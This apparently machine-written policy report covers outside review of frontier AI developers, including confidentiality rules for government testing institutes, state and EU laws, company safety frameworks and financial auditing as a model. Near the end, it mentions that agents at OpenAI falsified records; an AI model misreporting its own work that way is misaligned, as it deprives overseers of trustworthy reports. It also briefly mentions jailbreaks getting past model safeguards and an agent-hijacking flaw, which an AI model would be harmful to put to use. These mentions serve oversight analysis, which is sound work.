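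An OpenAI employee who told the attorney general that the company was hiding a catastrophic danger might therefore have legal protection, but one who gave METR an extra document to help it understand a set of transcripts probably would not, however useful the document was. Reviewers mostly need staff to point out that a table leaves out last month's tests or that an official answer is slightly wrong, rather than to make accusations.

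Legal remedies for retaliation also take time. An employee who proves retaliation may win compensation or reinstatement, but the review will probably be over by then, and colleagues will have seen the dismissal long before the verdict.

The developer could solve part of the problem in its agreement with the reviewer. It could tell staff in writing which reviewers they may talk to, on which subjects and through which channels, and promise not to punish honest answers within those limits. Anthropic's agreement for METR's investigation of its security incidents permits employees to share confidential information. A promise not to punish employees would be more valuable if the company also had to show its evidence to an independent person before dismissing anyone who had recently helped a reviewer.

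## Confidentiality duties of government reviewers

A US official who reveals a developer's secret may have committed a crime, whereas a METR researcher who does so has normally broken a contract. Government reviewers therefore have more reason to keep quiet than private ones, and developers have some reason to show them more.

Governments also have secret information that nonprofits lack, and a tester may need it to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work. METR had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards but did not test its chemical, biological or hacking abilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is better placed to test these. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, and developers frequently give it models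 with reduced or removed safeguards.

### Four sources of silence

If a government institute tests a model and publishes nothing, there are four possible reasons, and outsiders often can't tell which one applies.

| Source of silence | What it covers | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement with the developer | Whatever the two sides agreed to keep confidential | The developer |
| The law on trade secrets | Business information that officials learn through their work | The developer, or another law that authorizes disclosure |
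| Classification | Information that could harm national security | The government |
| The institute's own choice | Anything it could publish but would rather not | The institute or its superiors |

Classification is the biggest difference from private review, because the developer's consent doesn't end it. If a secret government test finds that a model is harmless, the developer can waive its own confidentiality rights, but the result stays secret until the government declassifies it. Classification may also spare the developer some embarrassment when a test finds that a model is dangerous, even if the developer never asked for secrecy.

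### The United States

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, covers trade secrets as well as a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus" and its income and spending (official text in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). The failure rate that Anthropic privately gave METR for an automated scan could arguably count as information about Anthropic's operations.

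An official who discloses such information without legal authority can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both, and must lose their job, according to PolicyRisk's *Disclosure of Confidential Information Generally*. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC, a service that tracks federal enforcement, lists two for fiscal year 2026 in *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. For most officials, losing the job is probably the more realistic threat.

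The Act forbids only disclosures not authorized by law, so officials can share information with other agencies as part of their work. CAISI does this routinely. Evaluators from across government may join its tests, and a task force of experts from several agencies gives it regular feedback. A secret that a developer shares with CAISI may therefore reach more people than one shared with METR, including people in agencies that buy the developer's products.

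The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. In 2019, the Supreme Court held that such information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A nondisclosure agreement provides that assurance. Agencies generally have to notify a company before they release its information, and the company can sue to stop them.

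Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act may not protect scores from CAISI's own tests. Courts have generally held that it does not cover information the government produced itself, unless releasing it would reveal what the company had supplied. But the Trade Secrets Act also covers what officials learn from examinations they carry out, so a CAISI employee who published a model's scores without permission might break that law, even if a member of the public could obtain the same scores by requesting them. The two rules are consistent because the Trade Secrets Act allows disclosures authorized by law, including those the Freedom of Information Act requires.

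The government can classify its scores for AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model, under confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require a public version.

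CAISI's agreements with developers add further confidentiality duties. NIST, its parent agency, said in May that the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements. The announcement gave no terms for publication, so readers can't tell whether a developer may veto or redact a CAISI report, though they can tell for several of METR's reviews.

### The United Kingdom

Staff of the UK AI Security Institute are civil servants, so the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to them. They commit an offense if they make a damaging disclosure about security and intelligence, defense or international relations without lawful authority. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, and there is no public interest defense. Officials may still share information with other departments when their duties call for it.

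The Act also covers confidential information from foreign governments. If CAISI gives the UK institute a finding in confidence, a British official who publishes it could commit an offense even if the finding looks harmless, because the breach of confidence may be enough to show that damage was likely. Joint testing can therefore make results harder to publish, even though it lets each institute see more.

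British criminal law protects developers' commercial secrets less than US criminal law does. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person who passes trade secrets to a foreign power can go to prison for up to 14 years. But Britain has no general equivalent of the US Trade Secrets Act for officials who simply publish them. A developer would have to rely on its agreement with the institute, civil service discipline, and its right to sue for breach of confidence.

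Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000, the institute can withhold information whose release would harm a company's commercial interests only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. This test does not apply to information from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, or to information whose release would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on. Someone who requests a score that the institute measured itself therefore has a better chance of getting it than someone who requests a document that a developer supplied in confidence.

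### The European Union

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* gives the confidentiality rule in the EU's AI Act. It binds the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, so it would also cover a private expert the Commission hired. They must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. They must also protect public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information, interests that the European Commission's *Recital 167* lists as well.

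The rule on trade secrets has an exception, taken from a 2016 EU directive, for cases such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. An official who revealed that a company was hiding a serious danger might be able to argue that this exception applied, an argument that a British official would not have under the Official Secrets Act. The exception would not protect someone who disclosed classified information.

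Authorities inside the EU can exchange information and issue warnings. They can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that protects it well enough. But under Article 78, authorities may request only data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it.

The article sets no penalty for a leak. National officials face whatever penalties their own country's law provides, so the consequences of the same disclosure could vary between member states. Commission officials can face discipline up to dismissal under the EU's staff rules.

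Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticized Article 78 from the regulators' side, arguing that it appears to weigh companies' secrets against regulators' needs but creates a structural imbalance in practice. The post proposed giving regulators confidential but enforceable access. That would help officials who can't get a document but would do little for a citizen who wants to know what the officials concluded from it.

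### What the institutes have published

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing* reported that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart and give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

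Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They gave the companies their findings privately, then published reports within about a month of each model's release. The reports named the models, gave scores and included unwelcome results. In the American institute's tests, for example, publicly known tricks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. So neither trade secrets law nor an agreement with a developer necessarily prevents a government institute from publishing criticism.

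Readers have learned much less about most of CAISI's later work. In May 2026, NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, but it did not list the models or the results. The following month, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on what leading models could do. If those reports are right, CAISI's superiors chose some of the silence since then, and developers could not end it by waiving their rights.

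CAISI had been more open about models whose developers had given it nothing in confidence. In September 2025, it published a detailed comparison of leading American models with publicly downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The comparison was useful to customers, but a public record mostly about foreign models would mislead readers about which companies' models have problems.

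American developers have sometimes told the public what the institutes found. NIST (2025) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements because of work by CAISI and the UK institute, and directed readers to the companies' blog posts for details. According to OpenAI's post, CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

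Telling the company first was sensible, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would have helped attackers. But leaving the company to describe the flaw afterwards can mislead readers. If an institute reports ten flaws and the developer repairs seven and writes only about those, readers will think it fixed everything. The institute could prevent this by publishing how many flaws it reported and how many are still open, which would reveal very little to attackers.

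The British institute has often published results without linking them to particular companies. In May 2024, it reported tests of five models that it identified only by colors. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and mostly described the direction of progress. For example, the institute reported that its experts had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, although this took hours rather than minutes on some newer models. Such findings can tell policymakers a lot, but they don't help a hospital choose between two models.

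Its 2026 alignment case study was more open, since Souly and colleagues named all four models. This may have been easier because the developers had little reason to object to a finding of no sabotage, and describing the scenarios would not help anyone build a weapon.

### A confirmed finding with no details

In early December 2026, British and American officials confirmed a serious discovery about cryptography without telling the public what it was. On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

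The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA.

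Even without details, the confirmation was useful because it gave people responsible for important systems another reason to replace old encryption. Whitehouse said the agency's deadlines, which run to the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, were not optional. But readers don't know how much independent checking supported the word "valid". British experts may have worked through the mathematics themselves or relied partly on American work. Agreement between two governments is stronger evidence if each has done its own analysis.

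Secrecy is also easier to defend here than for many AI threat models. The known remedy is to replace the weak algorithms, and once people have done so, officials can publish the details with much less risk. A finding that a model can help a novice make a pathogen may stay dangerous to publish for much longer, because nobody can replace the human biology that the pathogen attacks.

### The case for secrecy and its cost

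Some government findings should stay secret. A report on which steps of a weapons plan a model got right could help an attacker even if the model never becomes public. Publishing the test questions would let developers train their models on them, which would make later scores less meaningful. Developers might also refuse voluntary testing if they expected officials to publish what they learned.

None of these reasons requires complete silence. A government could publish the model's name, the date of the test, whether the safeguards were on, and a broad conclusion. Once the model was on sale, these details would give an attacker little help, though before release even the name might be a commercial secret.

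Secrecy leaves few people able to catch a mistake. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes this criticism of the June executive order, under which the NSA director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The article proposes bringing in research centers that the government funds under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. Adding one would take time, but it would provide a technical check without publishing anything.

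That is a good way to catch errors, but it would not make the process independent of the government. Under the proposal, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. A center that depends on defense contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that its standard was badly designed. The article also proposed that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which outsiders could check.

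In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the government is now choosing which companies can release their products, with no outside oversight, and that it has previously retaliated against AI companies. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that published the page, is suing over the secrecy of the framework the administration set up under the June order. The order does not authorize compulsory approval of models, so the system is voluntary on paper, but a developer that depends on government contracts may not feel free to refuse. Outsiders can't judge how voluntary the system is in practice without seeing the framework and how officials apply it.

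### What legislators, inspectors and courts can obtain

Legislators can sometimes see an institute's secrets even if the public can't. In the US, the Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. Congressional committees can demand documents and question officials, in secret if necessary, though an administration may delay or claim a privilege. In Britain, a parliamentary committee can call for papers from the department that runs the AI Security Institute, which is more direct than asking Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Ministers may resist, and the committee has limited means of forcing them to comply.

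An inspector general, who investigates a US agency from within, may be better suited to checking the details. The Commerce Department's inspector general has a legal right to the department's records, including NIST's, and could compare CAISI's private findings with its public statements. The inspector could also find out whether anyone ordered CAISI to stop publishing, and if so, who. But the White House offices that helped design the new framework have no inspector general of their own.

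Courts mostly decide whether a record can stay secret, not whether its risk assessment is correct. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge reviews an agency's refusal to release a record afresh, and the agency has to justify the refusal, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in a case involving the Justice Department. The judge can order the agency to release a record it improperly withheld, but judges usually give considerable weight to officials' views on what would harm national security.

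Judges can also examine evidence privately. In a case about a secret legal memo on US strikes against boats, Engelmayer (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled in *Opinion & Order* that a presidential privilege might protect the whole memo. But the privilege can lapse if officials circulate a document too widely, so he ordered the government to show the court, in private, who had received it. The government objected that even this would violate the separation of powers, but Engelmayer called its arguments baseless. Members of Congress could already read the memo, and some publicly criticized its reasoning, which shows that legislators can sometimes dispute a secret document without publishing it.

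Protect Democracy's lawsuit will test how far these powers extend to AI. The group requested the White House framework for testing AI models on August 7, 2026, and sued on September 1. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House still had not released it. The group narrowed its request five days later, but on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had made in September.

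The government did have to provide an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes:

| Records | Main grounds for withholding them |
|---|---|
| The framework itself, seven pages dated July 31 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileges for advice and internal deliberation |
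| A seven-page draft executive order, which the government cited on the framework's legal authority | The same privileges |
| 28 records, mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early | National security, the cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

The index shows outsiders the government's grounds for withholding each record. The government cites confidential business information as a ground for withholding the emails, which it says draw on companies' customer lists. It doesn't cite that ground for the framework, so the developers' commercial secrets don't explain why the public can't read the rules it contains. To get either the framework or the emails, Protect Democracy would have to overcome every ground the government has given for withholding them, because one valid ground is enough to withhold a record.

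Delay limits this kind of check even when the requester wins. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reported that the backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer even simple ones. After a wait that long, a requester could receive the government's view of models that developers had already replaced.

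## What laws, codes and company commitments promise reviewers

METR could study Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's transcripts because the companies allowed it to. Several laws, codes and company policies now cover outside review. How much they would help a reviewer that a developer wants to keep out depends on whether a review must take place, what the developer must show the reviewer, how long the work may last, what the reviewer may publish, and what happens if the developer refuses.

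### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting said they expected these duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Signing the code is voluntary, and in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

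A signatory must test a model for the risks it has identified and also have qualified outside evaluators do so. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two exemptions. One applies if the signatory can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, and the other applies if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first should rarely help a signatory with its most capable new model, since no comparable model will have been through the process. The second could help a signatory that looks for evaluators late or offers terms that good ones won't accept, although the code expects signatories to start looking early.

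The code is unusually specific about access. It says evaluators should get what they need for their tests, which may include the chain of thought, the model's activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. METR had ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 and about fifteen to evaluate GPT-5. Neither company necessarily broke the code, because the right amount of time depends on the risk and the method, and a developer may use several evaluators.

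Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to a model after its release. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after they learn of a finding, and can ask for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would increase the danger.

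This rules out a permanent veto, but only for people who test released models. It doesn't clearly protect someone who reviews a developer's written reasoning, as Jurkovic and colleagues did in October 2026 while Anthropic held a veto. It also doesn't protect the developer's own staff. The chairs thought existing whistleblower protections were too limited and asked the EU's AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

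A signatory that uses no outside evaluator has to justify this to the AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the AI Act's rules on these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't explicitly require outside evaluation, so a company that never signed the code could try to show that it manages its risks well enough without it.

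### California and New York

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires no outside audit. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators removed this requirement in amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, which brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

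Both states instead require disclosure. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties to assess that risk. When it releases a new model, it must also summarize the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for these documents as identical. A company that used no outside evaluators could presumably comply by saying so.

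The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act lets a developer redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator might therefore be able to obtain the removed passages later, but outside reviewers have no right to read them.

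The Act's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so a company can let outsiders test an unreleased model before publishing its release documents.

The laws could also make a voluntary promise enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, while in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The risk of a penalty also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep promises to reviewers vague or leave them out of the framework.

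### Illinois and a stalled New York bill

In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed an act making it the first US state to require a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. It does not take effect until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

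*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors will check whether a company has followed its own standards. This is narrower than reviewing a threat model. Suppose a company's framework covers novices who want to build a biological weapon but not trained biologists. If the company ran every test it had promised, it would pass the audit even if its model were most dangerous in the hands of biologists.

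The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced by Senator Gounardes in May, would require large developers to hire an outside "verifier" each year and would also set the terms of the review. The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted versions of its published safety documents, everything it had submitted to the state's new AI office, and any other material reasonably necessary for the work. The developer could not make payment depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial stake in the other.

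Besides checking compliance, the verifier would assess whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings. A verifier with those powers could have compared Anthropic's public "not yet by a factor of 2" with the less definite private version, if it had received the full text.

Within 60 days of finishing its report, the verifier would have to publish a summary without trade secrets or dangerous details. The full report would be exempt from public records requests, but the attorney general and the state's AI office could read it on request. The bill doesn't specify how much time a verifier should have. Regulations due by July 2028 would set the exact level of access and what could be redacted. From 2029, developers could use only verifiers accredited by the state.

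In late July, FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) still listed the bill's May 15 referral to a Senate committee as the last action. Congress could also override state laws of this kind, as the White House has urged it to do.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

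The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a timetable. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

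The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will apply. An auditor hired that early could warn a company that a proposed standard is too weak to be worth checking. But an auditor that helps write the standard will later be judging its own advice.

In Mascellino's account, the auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord gives the public no stated right to read the report. A board can order changes that METR can't, so a private report could make a model safer. But outsiders would learn little from it, and a board that disliked the findings could ignore them without anyone else knowing.

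The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. If one of the six missed the December deadline, the government could embarrass it or threaten its contracts, but the accord sets no fine.

### What the companies promise

Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's main safety policy, took effect in February 2026 and calls for outside review of the company's risk reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic said it would choose expert reviewers without major conflicts of interest, give them an unredacted or minimally redacted report, and have them review it publicly. Anthropic also said that its models at the time did not require one of these reviews.

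METR and SecureBio reviewed the February report anyway, so Anthropic has done more than its policy required. The policy still matters because it sets a minimum if Anthropic becomes less willing to go beyond it. The promise of a "minimally redacted" report is weak because Anthropic decides what counts as minimal, and a reviewer who never sees the full text can't easily dispute that decision. The promise also covers the report but not necessarily the records behind it, where METR found the missing survey answer.

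California may not be able to enforce the promise. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its scaling policy as voluntary. The state can penalize the company for breaking the framework, but the framework may not cover commitments that appear only in the scaling policy. The company would still be liable for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

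OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework leaves more to the company's judgment. OpenAI commits to working with outside testers if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. It applies a similar condition to outside tests of its safeguards. OpenAI can therefore follow the framework without arranging an outside test if it sees no need for one. Its internal safety advisory group may also seek independent expert opinions but doesn't have to.

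Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, also leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion. Neither framework promises reviewers a full risk report, a minimum amount of time or a right to publish. METR's agreements with OpenAI and Google for its *Frontier Risk Report* gave it much stronger rights than these policies do, but the agreements covered only that project.

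### How often the texts set terms

| Text | Is a review required? | What must the reviewer see? | For how long? | What may the reviewer publish? | What if the developer refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, with two exemptions | What the tests need, including a version with few safeguards where appropriate | 20 business days, as an example | Findings on released models, normally after a delay of at most 30 business days | It must justify itself to the AI Office; breaches of the AI Act can bring fines |
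| California's SB 53 | No | Not set | Not set | Not set | No penalty for having no reviewer |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Not set | Not set | Not set | No penalty for having no reviewer |
| New York bill S 10373 (not law) | Yes, every year | Unredacted documents and other necessary material | Not set | A summary within 60 days of finishing | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Yes | No terms announced | No date for finishing | Reports go to the board; no right to publish announced | No legal penalty |
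| Anthropic's policy | In certain circumstances | A full or minimally redacted risk report | No period announced | A public review | Anthropic can change the policy |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | If OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Not set | Not set | Not set | OpenAI can change the framework |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | At the company's discretion | Not set | Not set | Not set | The company can change the framework |

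These texts call for a review more often than they specify how it should work. The most neglected term is how long a review should last. Only the EU code suggests a number of days, and that number is for testing a model, which usually takes less time than investigating how a company trained it. A developer can weaken a review by making it short. For example, METR's team at OpenAI would have missed the agents' falsified records if it had published after its second visit.

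The most detailed terms are also in a voluntary code, while the binding laws of California and New York set none. Compromise probably explains some of this. Legislators and companies can agree on the need for outside scrutiny before they agree on who may read the training data. A short text like the accord can also apply to companies as different as Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and Anthropic. But when a text leaves terms open, the reviewer has to negotiate them with the company under review.

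### Whether the law should guarantee access

The argument for binding rights is that a reviewer who needs the developer's consent has a reason to accept a redaction or drop a question in order to be invited back. If the law guaranteed access, the developer could no longer punish an unwelcome finding by withholding the next set of records. It also couldn't shop around for the reviewer with the least demanding terms, since every reviewer would have the same minimum rights.

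California's working group on AI policy supported independent assessment on similar grounds, calling outside assessment of risk, along with transparency, "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare" (quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois act in the state's House, compared the act to the safeguards governments introduced for cars, electricity and air travel, Capitol News Illinois reported. The comparison supports having rules, but reviewers of AI threat models are mostly trying to judge disasters that have never happened, without the decades of crashes from which aircraft inspectors can learn what to look for.

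One objection is that there aren't enough qualified reviewers. The EU code partly allows for this by excusing companies that can't find one, and OpenAI's framework has a similar condition. METR's team inside Anthropic has six people. Teams of that size at all six companies in the accord would need 36 people, and many qualified people already work for the companies. The chairs of the EU code described an extremely tight market for such talent even when discussing only the AI Office's own recruitment.

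The shortage is a good argument against a four-week deadline but a weaker one against a duty that begins in 2028, because consulting firms and nonprofits have more reason to train reviewers if they know companies will have to hire them. A law could also cover only the few largest developers at first, as the state laws already do. Accreditation might initially make the shortage worse by excluding some people who could learn on the job, so the New York bill sensibly lets developers choose unaccredited verifiers until 2029.

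Developers also object on security grounds. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR's embedded team. A legal right to such details would give more people access to them, and a careless reviewer could do lasting damage. But a law can also impose duties on reviewers. Casper and colleagues doubt that contracts alone can control visiting auditors, which is a reason to write access and confidentiality into the same statute. The New York bill would do this by having the state regulate both.

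The objection that audits become box-ticking is harder to answer. It applies most to laws like Illinois's, under which the company writes the standard that the auditor applies. A company with a vague framework would pass more easily than one with a demanding one. Even the New York bill would have the verifier report only where a framework needs more clarity and detail "in order to better assess compliance", not whether it leaves out a serious threat. A statute could list the required tests instead, but if Cotra is right that the field has no settled methods for measuring some of the largest risks, reviewers might soon be obliged to run useless tests.

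However, a law could guarantee reviewers the full risk report, the underlying records, conversations with staff and enough time, and let them decide what to examine instead of prescribing a fixed list of tests. It could also require them to say whether the developer had overlooked a plausible route to catastrophe. Reviewers might still do this badly, but the developer could no longer choose the questions and so prevent them from looking for overlooked routes.

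## What financial auditing offers as a model

Company law gives financial auditors many of the rights that reviewers of AI risk reports have to negotiate. In a statutory audit, an independent accountant examines the yearly accounts prepared by a company's directors and publishes an opinion on them. The public never sees the auditor's working papers, which record the evidence behind the opinion, but investors and banks still rely on the opinion.

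In Britain, *Companies Act 2006, Part 16* requires every company to have an audit unless it qualifies for an exemption, such as for small or dormant companies. Shareholders with at least 10% of an exempt company's shares can still demand one. A company that is required to have an audit can't refuse because it dislikes the terms, whereas an AI developer can usually refuse a review.

### The right to records and answers

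*Companies Act 2006, Section 499* gives auditors access "at all times" to a company's books and accounts. They can also require information from the company's UK subsidiaries and from anyone who is an officer or employee, or was one at the time in question. If AI reviewers had the same right, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed would still have to answer their questions about working there.

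This duty also protects staff to some extent. An employer would have trouble calling an answer a breach of confidence if the law required the employee to give it. Prosecutors can't use the answer against the employee in a criminal trial unless the charge is misleading the auditor.

Section 499 exempts legally privileged material. Anthropic withholds such material from METR's embedded team too, but it also withholds customer data and its models' architecture. A bank could not withhold customers' accounts from its auditor as confidential, because the auditor also has a duty of confidentiality.

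Section 500 requires a parent company to take reasonable steps to get the information an auditor needs from its foreign subsidiaries. Section 501 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give an auditor materially false or misleading information, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison. Someone who fails to answer promptly can be fined, unless doing so wasn't reasonably practicable. An honest mistake, like Anthropic's first answer to METR about pressure on the chain of thought, would not be a crime, but people still have a reason to check before they answer because the offence covers recklessness.

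In the United States, public companies must file audited accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally does not accept an audit opinion limited by missing evidence. A company that withholds evidence from its auditor therefore risks losing access to the stock market. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 also forbids directors and officers from coercing or fraudulently misleading an auditor. Like the SEC, an AI regulator could reject any risk report whose reviewer had not seen enough evidence. Governments could do this without giving reviewers a right to enter a company's offices.

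Auditors on both sides of the Atlantic collect signed statements from managers but may not treat them as sufficient evidence on their own. If a company says it has £40 million in a bank, its auditor will normally ask the bank to confirm it. Under the international standard on such statements, an auditor must also refuse to give an opinion if managers won't confirm that they have provided all the relevant information. AI reviewers have often had to accept less. For Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it.

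### The four opinions

*International Standard on Auditing (UK) 705 (Revised June 2016)*, from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), explains when an auditor must depart from a clean opinion. The FRC published an updated edition, *ISA (UK) 705*, in 2025.

The choice depends on whether an error is material and whether it is pervasive. An error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. It is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand them.

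| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example for a company reporting a £10 million profit |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The auditor has enough evidence and finds no material misstatement | The only error is £20,000 |
| Qualified | There is a material error that is not pervasive, or missing evidence could hide one | The company has overvalued its stock by £1 million |
| Adverse | The auditor has enough evidence to find that errors are material and pervasive | The company invented most of its sales |
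| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence, and undetected errors could be material and pervasive | A fire destroyed most of the sales records |

An auditor who gives a qualified opinion must state that the accounts are sound "except for" the problem. The FRC rules out wording such as "subject to" because it isn't clear or forceful enough. The auditor must also explain the problem and, where practicable, quantify it.

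If a company omits information that accounting rules require it to disclose, the auditor must normally include that information in the audit report, provided this is lawful and practicable. AI reviewers have no similar power. METR can tell readers that Anthropic removed important evidence, but it can't publish the evidence.

An unqualified opinion is a judgment about a company's accounts, not about how well the company is doing. Auditors can give one to a company that lost a lot of money, as long as its accounts show the loss. In the same way, a reviewer could give an unqualified opinion on a risk report in which an AI company honestly rated the danger as high. People who hear that the company "passed its audit" could easily think the danger is low.

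### When the company limits the audit

Auditors call a restriction on their evidence a scope limitation if they can't get enough evidence in some other way. The cause may be an accident, such as a fire that destroys records, or the auditor's late appointment. Managers may also impose the restriction, for example by refusing to let the auditor watch a stock count.

If managers impose a serious limitation after the audit has begun, the auditor has to:

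1. ask them to remove it;
2. tell the board, if they refuse, and look for other evidence;
3. qualify the opinion, if the missing evidence could hide errors that are material but not pervasive;
4. withdraw, if the hidden errors could be pervasive and withdrawal is practicable and legal, or otherwise disclaim an opinion.

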